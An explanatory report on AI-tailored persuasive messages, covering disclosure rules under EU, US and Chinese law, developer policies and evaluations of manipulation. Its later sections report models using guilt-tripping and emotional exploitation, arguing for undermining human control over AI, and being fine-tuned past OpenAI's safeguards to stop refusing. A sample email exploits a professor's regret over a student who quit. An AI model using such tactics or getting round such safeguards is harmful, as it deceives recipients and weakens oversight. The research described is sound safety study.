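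Hiding AI use is riskier in a long relationship. If each email has an independent 5% chance of revealing that the student used AI, the chance that at least one of 20 emails does so is about 64%. Lindqvist might then also doubt the emails that had seemed sincere. A dating app user who writes to a match for a week faces less of this risk, at least until the two meet.

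## Rules on disclosing AI-written and tailored messages

A sender who admits to using AI can reveal more or less about how. The student could tell Professor Lindqvist about:

- the use of AI: "A chatbot helped me write this."
- the optimization goal: "I asked it to make me sound deferential and careful."
- the inference about the recipient: "It assumed that you are strict about deadlines."

Hancock and colleagues asked in 2020 whether it is enough to disclose that AI was involved or whether people should also learn what the system was trying to achieve. One of their examples was Duplex, a Google assistant that said "um" and "mm-hmm" while booking an appointment by phone in a 2018 demonstration. It did not disclose that it was a machine, and critics accused Google of deceiving the person who answered. When a model tailors a message, readers may also want to know what it inferred about them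 so that they can correct it.

Most disclosure laws cover only the use of AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, however, revealing the chatbot's instructions made people harder to persuade, while the AI label alone did not.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places some transparency duties on providers and others on deployers. Providers develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Deployers are the people and organisations that use such systems professionally. The table follows the wording in EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, which reproduces the amended article.

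| Duty | Who has it | What people can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious | Provider | AI use |
| Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them | Provider | AI use, if someone checks |
| Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them into categories from biometric data | Deployer | That the system is operating |
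| Label deepfakes | Deployer | AI use |
| Label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | AI use |

None of these duties requires disclosing what a system is optimized for. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the only duty that concerns inferences applies to biometric data, such as facial images, and the notice it requires does not have to explain why the system is operating. A commercial version of Wei and colleagues' heart-rate-sensing chatbot would probably need such a notice before the first conversation, but a chatbot that inferred the same emotions from typed text would not.

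Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, so all five duties now apply to both old and new systems. The same regulation postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including emotion recognition, until at least December 2027. For now, people are entitled to the notice but not to most of the other safeguards. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

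#### Marking text

In June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how providers can mark their output. Companies that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply, while others have to prove this in some other way. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, the code's measures for providers include digitally signed metadata and a watermark that people can't perceive.

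These methods work less well for text than for images. Copying a draft from a chat window into an email removes any metadata. A text watermark is usually a slight statistical preference for certain words, which is hard to detect in a short message and gets weaker with editing. Providers can also log what their systems write and compare a suspect text with the log. The law firm PLMJ reports that, under the code, logging is more suitable for text than fingerprinting but not sufficient by itself.

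The Commission's guidelines require providers to make detection available to anyone who may see the content. But according to PLMJ, the code restricts less reliable methods, such as watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists. This is reasonable because a false result could lead a supervisor to wrongly accuse a student of using AI. Still, it may leave ordinary recipients with no dependable way to check whether AI wrote an email.

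### A private message under the sender's own name

Suppose the student pastes three of Lindqvist's old emails into a chatbot, asks it to write an extension request that will suit Lindqvist, and sends the draft from their own account.

The duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI protects the student, who is talking to the chatbot, but not Lindqvist, because the European Commission limits the duty to direct interaction, which excludes AI output that another person passes on. But if the student lets an AI agent manage their inbox and the agent writes to people itself, it must disclose that it is AI and whom it is acting for, perhaps in a label at the top of the email. Providers can't avoid this just because a person could have intervened, so an agent that sends each email unless the student stops it would probably still have to disclose this.

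The marking duty does apply, because the chatbot generated the text, but it falls on the chatbot's provider, not the student. Whether it applied would be less clear if the student had written the email and asked only for a rewrite, since the Act exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the original. The version for Sam probably changes too much to be exempt, because it adds an invented guess about Sam's weekend. The version for Lindqvist kept the student's facts and mainly changed the tone.

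The European Commission gives two slightly different tests for such cases. Under its general explanation, editing stops being standard when a material change affects the text's "meaning, style or intent", so a change of style could be enough. But its list of examples requires marking for a rewrite that changes "style, structure and meaning", and the email to Lindqvist arguably doesn't change all three. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. A provider can't carry out a legal assessment of every email, so it may find it easier to mark everything.

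Neither of the two deployer duties that might seem relevant applies. The model inferred Lindqvist's preferences from written text, so the duty on systems that use biometric data doesn't cover it. The duty on published text doesn't apply either, because the email is private correspondence, which the Commission does not count as published even when people write it for professional purposes. The Act also exempts deployers' purely personal activity, and the Commission's examples include students who use AI for homework. A freelancer bidding for a job is acting professionally and falls outside that exemption, but the bid would normally still be private correspondence.

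Lindqvist could therefore learn at most that AI generated the text, and only if the mark survived and Lindqvist had a way to read it. The disclosures Article 50 requires would not reveal that the student asked to sound deferential or that the model had studied Lindqvist's emails.

The definition of "published" could also exempt tailored messages on a much larger scale. The European Commission counts a text as published only if it is accessible to an indeterminate and fairly large number of readers. An AI-written statement on a campaign's website meets that test and needs a label unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. If the campaign instead sends each voter a different email, each text has only one reader. A regulator might treat the whole mailing as one publication, but the campaign could argue that, under this definition, tailoring removes the duty to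 label.

### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some practices outright, and disclosure does not make them lawful. The bans began to apply in February 2025, and authorities must assess each case individually, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* explains. Three conditions have to be met for the ban on manipulation:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
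2. These materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The resulting decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second and third conditions exclude a great deal. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* notes that the thresholds make the ban on "manipulative AI" much narrower than it sounds, since the phrase alone seems to cover most of the modern consumer internet. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

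The ban covers distortion whether it is a technique's objective or its effect. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate. This matters for models trained to change people's minds, because a developer may reward success without choosing the methods the model learns.

The student's email would not meet these conditions even if the student had invented the flu, because a few extra days for a chapter is not significant harm. A service that spends several weeks building romantic trust in order to ask for money could meet all three. Its user could not easily claim the exemption for personal activity, because the Commission treats any activity that regularly brings economic benefit as professional.

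Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only if they distort behaviour and cause significant harm. This is the part of the Act that comes closest to regulating what a model infers about a recipient. It could apply if a lender's model identified people in serious debt and wrote each of them a message designed to exploit their fear of eviction. But it only prohibits certain uses of such inferences, and gives people no right to see what was inferred about them.

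### Data protection and the recipient's profile

Data protection law gives people more access to what a sender has inferred. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal characteristics, such as someone's interests, reliability or behaviour. A company that profiles customers to tailor its marketing must explain what it uses their data for, usually in a privacy notice. It must also give them a copy of their data on request. That copy should include much of the profile, because inferences about an identifiable person generally count as personal data. If customers object, the company must stop profiling them for direct marketing.

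The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so a dater who asks a chatbot to analyse a match's messages will usually owe the match no explanation, although the company running the chatbot still has duties. Even when recipients have a right to see a profile of themselves, the message doesn't have to mention it, and few people will ask for a profile they don't know exists.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to show, alongside each advertisement, the main criteria used to decide who sees it. Since October 2025, separate EU rules have required anyone who uses personal data to target political advertising online to get explicit consent first and to disclose how the targeting works. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU before those rules took effect.

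These rules were written mainly for advertisers that choose an audience for a finished advertisement. A platform might tell someone that it showed them an advertisement because they are over 50 and live in Lyon, but not that a model also rewrote the advertisement to sound more reassuring because it classified them as anxious.

### The United States and China

Hancock and colleagues discussed a 2018 California bill that would have required anyone using a social bot to disclose it. The narrower law that California passed later that year prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity only when the purpose is to deceive them about the content of a message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The law defines a bot as an online account whose actions or posts are all or nearly all automated. It therefore doesn't cover the student's email or an automated dating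 conversation that isn't meant to sell anything.

Newer state laws also mostly concern people who talk to a machine. Maine's 2025 law requires businesses to tell consumers they are dealing with a chatbot if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Utah requires a business using generative AI to disclose it when a consumer clearly asks. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio, but as passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, it does not cover text.

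New York has gone further for prices. Since November 2025, businesses that use personal data to set an individual price have had to state next to the price that an algorithm set it using that data. Customers learn that the price is tailored, but not what the algorithm inferred about them. It would be easy to write a similar notice for marketing emails, such as "We adapted this message using your personal data."

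China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover text. Services that generate text must generally add a visible label and must put a hidden one in the file's metadata. Users who post AI-generated content online must declare it, and platforms check for the hidden labels. A provider may supply text without the visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. Pasting the text into a private email probably doesn't count as publishing it, so the recipient may see no label. The labels identify content as AI-generated but do not reveal what the message was optimized for or what was inferred about the recipient.

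### Norms outside the law

Dating apps have concentrated on fake people and pictures. In 2024 Bumble let users report profiles for AI-generated photographs or videos, which does not help someone who suspects that a match's messages came from a chatbot. In the EU, a dating app that offers its own writing tool counts as a provider and must ensure that the output is marked as AI-generated. It can rely on the model developer's mark but remains responsible for complying. The dater who sends the message has no duty to tell the match that they used the tool.

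Employers can ask more of applicants than the law does. In early 2025 Anthropic told job applicants not to use AI assistants in their applications. It relaxed the rule that summer, asking applicants to write their own first drafts but allowing them to refine the drafts with its model, Claude. The employer learns less about how much AI contributed than it would from a disclosure, but the relaxed rule is meant to preserve what the employer wants to learn from the application. It also depends on applicants' honesty.

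Schools have tended to regulate students' use of AI before teachers' use. The International Baccalaureate, which runs school examinations worldwide, requires students to credit AI-generated text in their work. When Farooq and colleagues interviewed teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, in 2026, the province's school department had issued no official guidelines on teachers' use of AI. Yet a teacher who uses AI to draft feedback on a weak essay is also sending a tailored message, and the student may care whether the teacher read the essay.

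Disclosure can also show that AI was the wrong tool for a message. In 2023, administrators at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee sent students a condolence message after a mass shooting at another university. A note at the end credited ChatGPT, and the administrators apologised after students objected. They had been very open about using AI, but disclosure could not provide the personal attention that students expected.

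Research ethics is stricter than the AI Act about deceiving people. According to the European Commission, the Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so researchers studying whether people can recognise an AI voice need not tell them that the voice is AI. The researchers must still follow ethical standards and data protection law. The American Psychological Association's code allows deception only if a study's value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible, and it requires researchers to explain the deception as early as they can. The Zurich experiment on ChangeMyView drew complaints partly because the people involved had not consented.

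### Objections to mandatory disclosure

Hancock and colleagues considered it absurd to require a notice that software had autocorrected a message. If every corrected comma required a label, nearly all messages would have one and readers would learn nothing from it. The EU avoids this problem for spelling and grammar by exempting standard editing, and the Commission extends the exemption to AI translation. It is hard to decide where the exemption should end, because even a small edit, such as deleting "I think", can considerably change a reader's impression.

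A rule could instead depend on what the sender asks the AI to improve. Hancock and colleagues observed that people widely accept AI that makes a message clearer, but that it was less certain how they would regard AI that improves the impression a sender makes. Such a rule would require disclosure for "make me sound trustworthy" but not for "fix my grammar." However, the recipient can't see the prompt, and a sender could claim that almost any request was meant to improve clarity. The AI provider can see the prompt, though having companies classify the motives behind private messages would be a serious intrusion.

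#### Anonymous speech

Legal scholars cited by Hancock and colleagues warned that broad disclosure laws could threaten the right to speak anonymously, which the First Amendment protects in the United States. Enforcing a law against undisclosed bots requires some way to establish which accounts are automated. Someone who criticises their employer anonymously might have to identify themselves if accused of being a bot.

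The EU's marking rules largely avoid this problem because a mark can show that AI generated a text without showing who requested it. The European Commission says that providers should not process information about the content's creator in order to mark it. Its guidance on AI agents is harder to reconcile with anonymity, since an agent has to disclose whom it acts for. That makes sense for an agent negotiating a contract, but it would be a heavy burden on a dissident who uses one to answer questions from strangers. Having the agent disclose only that it is AI could protect the dissident.

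#### Accessibility

Disclosure could also burden people who need technology to communicate, such as text-to-speech users. A compulsory label might reveal a disability they would rather keep private, or lead readers to doubt words that are entirely the sender's own. The European Commission exempts assistive technology that only transforms a person's authentic input without altering its meaning.

This protects someone whose device speaks the sentences they type, but it may not protect someone with aphasia (a language impairment that often follows a stroke) who enters "Tuesday, tired, sorry" and has a model compose a full email. The model has to supply some of the meaning, so its provider might have to mark the text. A mark that only software can read would do less harm than a visible label, because most recipients would never see it.

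#### Too many labels

The Commission warns of "banner blindness", the tendency to stop noticing a label that appears everywhere. It therefore considers one clear notice before the first interaction sufficient in most cases, with reminders where the risks are greater, such as in conversations with AI companions. Machine-readable marks also reduce clutter, since only readers who want to check need to look for them. But these marks are a good solution only if the check works, which is doubtful for short emails.

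#### Disclosing goals and inferences

People have always tried to make a good impression without saying so. Nobody expects a job applicant to write "I chose these words to seem competent", and Hancock and colleagues noted that business exchanges are often openly strategic. Disclosing what a model inferred about a recipient can also offend them. If the student told Professor Lindqvist that a model had judged the professor to be rigid, Lindqvist would learn something true about the email but would probably resent it.

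These objections are strong for a message from one person to another, but much weaker for an organisation that tailors messages to thousands of people. A campaign can test which wording works, while each reader sees only their own version. The campaign could describe its goal and the data it used in one notice for the whole mailing, which would take little effort per message. Recipients could ask to see their own profiles, so the campaign would not need to include its unflattering guesses about them in every email.

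## Limits that developers and designers place on tailored persuasion

Suppose the student pastes a year of Professor Lindqvist's emails into a chatbot. In one of them, Lindqvist regrets not noticing that Marta, a doctoral student who quit last spring, was struggling. The student asks for the extension request most likely to succeed, and gets:

> Dear Professor Lindqvist, I know how hard it was for you when Marta left. I had flu this week and am struggling to finish the chapter. Could I have until Tuesday?

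The EU's ban on manipulative AI would not cover this email, so any limit would have to come from the company behind the chatbot or from the design of the writing tool.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens someone's ability to reason. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers facts and reasons that the person can examine. A message might be manipulative because its content is false, it exploits a vulnerability or its aim is hidden.

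The email contains nothing false if the student had flu and the chapter is late. It could still mislead, because "struggling" next to Marta's name suggests that this student may quit too. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, so a message can be entirely true and still be manipulative.

The email exploits a vulnerability, because Lindqvist's regret about Marta has no bearing on whether someone with flu needs four more days. If the student were thinking of quitting, Marta's case would be relevant, and Lindqvist would probably want to know. An appeal to emotion is therefore acceptable when the facts justify the emotion.

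The student openly asks for more time but hides the aim of mentioning Marta. Most ordinary self-presentation would fail a strict version of this test. A message passes a narrower version if it would still work on a reader who knew how the sender had put it together. Lindqvist might still grant the extension because of the flu, but would probably be angry at the sentence about Marta.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. If Lindqvist would have agreed to a plain request anyway, the email didn't change the decision, but it still played on the professor's regret. Companies that test a model before release have good reason to examine the process, because they can see what the model writes before it affects any customers.

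### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited using its services to manipulate or deceive people, exploit their vulnerabilities or campaign politically. They also prohibited profiling people or inferring sensitive attributes about them. Read literally, that could cover a student who has ChatGPT analyse a professor's emails, though OpenAI presumably meant larger operations. In 2025 the Model Spec, the company's rules for model behaviour, allowed general political arguments but not ones that exploited the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them.

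Anthropic used to prohibit all campaign and lobbying content. In September 2025 it narrowed the ban to political uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. In January 2026 it published a constitution for its model, Claude. The constitution says Claude should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses and should influence them only by legitimate means, such as evidence and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant.

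That rule governs what Claude says on its own behalf. Under the constitution, Claude should weigh the likely harm when a user wants help persuading someone else. A ghostwritten email falls under this looser standard, and the request to Lindqvist could do so little harm that Claude might be free to write it.

### Whether companies track persuasion as a severe risk

AI developers also publish risk frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with such a framework in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The developers disagree about whether these frameworks should cover persuasion.

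OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and weapons in its first framework, from December 2023. It dropped persuasion from the second version in April 2025 and said it would deal with it through its usage policies, rules for model behaviour and investigations of misuse. Anthropic's framework of May 2025 had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but none for persuasion.

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework. The company said that it had developed new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still includes the risk and describes its threshold as "exploratory". A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and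 behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

Such a model needs a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the company releases it widely. Google DeepMind recommends protecting it against theft to the same level as models that could help with biological weapons. It argues against costlier protection because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

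Google DeepMind may consider what other companies' public models can do when it judges the remaining risk. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, one more release adds little danger. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if every company followed it, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them.

Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm, though not for manipulation, so the framework doesn't apply to one email or even a fairly large number of them. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities xAI assessed, along with weapons and cybersecurity.

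### Testing what models will argue for

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures whether a model tries to persuade someone, regardless of success. It has 600 statements in six categories, ranging from harmless opinions to calls for torture and mass murder. The tested model is told to persuade a user of one statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who disagrees and explains why, so the model can tailor its arguments to those reasons. A separate evaluator, also GPT-4o, judges whether each reply attempts to persuade.

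GPT-4o argued for 59 of the 100 most harmful statements, but it refused every time the researchers asked it to help carry out the same acts. Its safeguards evidently covered requests for help much better than requests to persuade someone else to act.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, repeated the test in February 2026 on models from the previous six months.

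| Model | Attempts on the most harmful statements |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% |
| Claude 4 Opus | about 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | near 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | about 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | about 25% |

Changing the reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, made no difference for GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. The original prompt included two sentences that described the exchange as research and urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. When these were removed, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade on 75% of the statements.

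All three companies have since released newer models, so the ranking may have changed. But the results show that developers can train a model to refuse nearly all of the extreme requests. They had made less progress on conspiracy theories and arguments for undermining human control over AI, where GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of the time.

The evaluator agreed with the majority view of three human raters on 84% of a sample that included many hard cases. Using other models as evaluators changed GPT-4o's rate by up to about ten points but left it above 50%. The simulated user matters less here than in tests of whether persuasion works, because this test examines what the model writes.

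### Testing the tactics models choose

A model can accept a harmless request and then use unfair methods to carry it out, as with the email about Marta. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents PersuSafety, which tests both whether a model agrees to help and how it persuades. The test has 472 unethical tasks, such as financial scams, and 100 ethically neutral ones. Eight models tried to persuade a recipient played by GPT-4o in up to 15 turns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated each conversation for 15 unfair tactics, including guilt-tripping and deception, scoring each tactic from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

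Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks, more than any other model, but relied heavily on unfair tactics in those it accepted. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's refusals do not predict its methods. The comparison is a little uneven, because each model's tactics were scored only on the tasks it had accepted, and Claude was also the judge.

The neutral tasks are more informative about tailoring. Liu and colleagues ran them with and without telling the persuading model about the recipient's weak points, for example that the person was anxious or avoided conflict.

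| Model and tactic | Weak points hidden | Weak points shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, manipulative emotional appeals | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guilt-tripping | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, manipulative emotional appeals | 0.47 | 1.07 |

Nobody asked the models to exploit this information. But a profile that lists someone's vulnerabilities may read like a hint to use them, and the study did not compare these profiles with ones that listed ordinary facts, such as a preference for short emails. GPT-4o's average score for unfair tactics on neutral tasks also rose from 0.24 to 0.29 when it had a deadline or faced a penalty for failing. People often ask for help with a message when they are under pressure themselves.

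### Testing on people

Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, measured both tactics and effects in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, or read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they could back their view with part of a bonus payment, for example by donating it to a campaign group that, unknown to them, did not exist.

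In one chat group, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. In the other, they gave it a hidden goal but no such instructions, and told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy chats, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic in the first group and 8.8% in the second. Both groups changed their views on policy more often than the people who read cards, but the difference between the two chat groups was not statistically significant. Instructions to manipulate made a difference in some other cases, such as getting people to switch their preferred supplement.

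Appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less movement towards the model's side, and disparaging other people with more. The model may have turned to guilt when a participant was already resisting, so this doesn't show that guilt backfires. Chatting worked best for investments and worst for supplements, and results from India differed from those in the UK and US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests only political arguments on Americans could therefore miss much of this variation.

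Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller test. According to Kowal and colleagues, the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated more than earlier models but saw no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues object that the test was too small to tell. The odds that people would switch sides were more than twice as high as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were very wide. Kowal and colleagues think the new model is probably more effective, which is the direction the estimates lean, though chance could also explain them.

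None of these experiments tested a model as a ghostwriter. Akbulut and colleagues say they leave out people who use a model to produce manipulative messages for others, and they suggest that future work study highly personalised manipulation. Someone reading a message from a friend or a student may be less guarded than someone talking to a chatbot.

### Design safeguards for the sender

Developers can design a writing tool to discourage manipulation without refusing to help. Most of the evidence for such designs comes from studies of other questions.

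#### Showing what the model has inferred

The TalkTuner dashboard let people see and correct a chatbot's estimates of them. A writing tool could similarly show senders its assumptions about the recipient. A student writing to Lindqvist might see "Lindqvist feels guilty about Marta and may be lenient" and be embarrassed into deleting it. PersonaMail's users edited settings of this kind and liked the resulting drafts better, but nobody measured whether the emails treated their recipients more fairly. Lindqvist, who has the best reason to object to the profile, would still not see it, and a more accurate profile would also help a sender who wants to manipulate the recipient.

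#### Limiting the traits a tool may use

A tool could consider the recipient's role, language and preferred message length but ignore their fears, grief and loneliness. PersuSafety supports this limit, because models used fewer unfair tactics when they did not know the recipient's weak points. Honest senders would probably lose little, because tailoring had only a small benefit in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

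The limit would be hard to enforce if the sender could paste in old emails. Models can infer a great deal from small cues, so hiding a field called "vulnerabilities" would not stop the model from inferring Lindqvist's regret. The tool would have to check both its inputs and its drafts for sensitive details.

Skladany (2025), in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, goes further and proposes banning information about human weaknesses from models' training data. But novels, advice columns and psychology textbooks are full of such information, and a model trained without it would probably be worse at comforting people. The ban also wouldn't have prevented the email about Marta, because the student supplied the weakness.

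#### Offering several tones without a default

People often send a model's draft with little or no editing, so a tool that shows only one draft strongly influences what they say. It could instead show a brief version, a warm one and a formal one in random order, with none preselected, so that the sender has to decide how to come across.

Offering users a choice of drafts might only shift the problem to the order of the drafts, since people in a hurry may pick whichever appears first. Developers could check for this by recording how often users choose the draft in each position. The choice also helps only if the options are good, so three drafts that all mention Marta would not help.

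#### Keeping the sender's own words

A tool can suggest changes to a draft instead of replacing it. The student's two-sentence draft didn't mention Marta, and a tool limited to spelling, grammar and clarity would not have added her. It would also have fewer chances to invent facts. Readers judged an AI-assisted apology less harshly when the AI had only corrected or translated it, so this design may also protect the sender's reputation.

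Limiting how much a tool can rewrite disadvantages people who find writing hard, who may benefit most from a full rewrite. A sensible compromise would be to let the tool rewrite freely but have it highlight any fact, feeling or personal reference that was not in the sender's draft.

### Tools for the recipient

Lindqvist could run incoming email through their own model, which might flag the sentence about Marta as irrelevant to the request or reduce the email to "Had flu, chapter late, asks for Tuesday". A plain summary would remove the pressure without accusing anyone, but it would also remove sincere warmth, which Lindqvist may want to read.

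Detecting AI text offers limited protection against persuasion. In the advertising study by Meguellati and colleagues, people who correctly recognised an ad as AI-generated were 21.2 percentage points less likely to prefer it. The researchers report that the AI ads still did better than human ones after they allowed for this penalty. Their estimate of the penalty may be too high or too low, since people may guess that an ad they dislike came from an AI.

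Recognising tailoring is even harder, because a recipient sees only one version of a message. Volunteers could pool the messages they received from a political campaign and compare them, but someone who receives a single email from a student has no other version to compare it with.

A tool that scores how persuasive a message is meant to be would probably be unreliable. Kowal and colleagues told models to write at different levels of persuasive intensity and had an evaluator guess the level. With 100 levels, GPT-4o was right about 2% of the time, barely better than chance. It was much better at deciding whether a message was persuasive at all, but that distinction doesn't help with a request for an extension, which is obviously meant to persuade.

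### Models outside a company's control

A company's policy does not bind someone who runs an open model on their own computer. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as a leading commercial model of 2024. Open models' refusals also offer little protection. In a student project in early 2026, Begmuratov ran part of the Attempt to Persuade Eval on four open models, which generated arguments for conspiracy theories 85% to 100% of the time. Safety training also worked less well in small models when the conversation was in Uzbek, a language with relatively little training text.

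Closed models have a similar weakness if the company lets customers fine-tune them. Kowal and colleagues got past the checks on OpenAI's fine-tuning service and trained GPT-4o to stop refusing. It then argued for 93% to 100% of the statements in each of the most harmful categories, compared with between 48% and 91% before. Google DeepMind says its recommended protections will work only if the whole industry adopts them. Even then, they would not cover the open models people have already downloaded.

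### When harmless and harmful requests look the same

A user might type: "Write a warm message to my grandmother. She's lonely and worries about money. Ask her to call me about her savings." The user may want to protect her from a scam or may be planning one. The wording is the same in both cases, and a rule against such requests would mostly turn away worried relatives.

A company can sometimes detect manipulation by looking at many requests together. An account that writes to forty lonely grandmothers is easy to recognise, but someone who manipulates one relative once leaves no such pattern. Looking for these patterns also requires the company to monitor private messages.

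A model can follow a limit on tactics even when the user's motive is unknown. It could write to the grandmother warmly, say plainly why the caller wants to talk about her savings, and leave out anything that plays on her loneliness. This would make the message less effective for a fraudster at almost no loss to a well-meaning relative. The fraudster could still add an appeal to her loneliness themselves.
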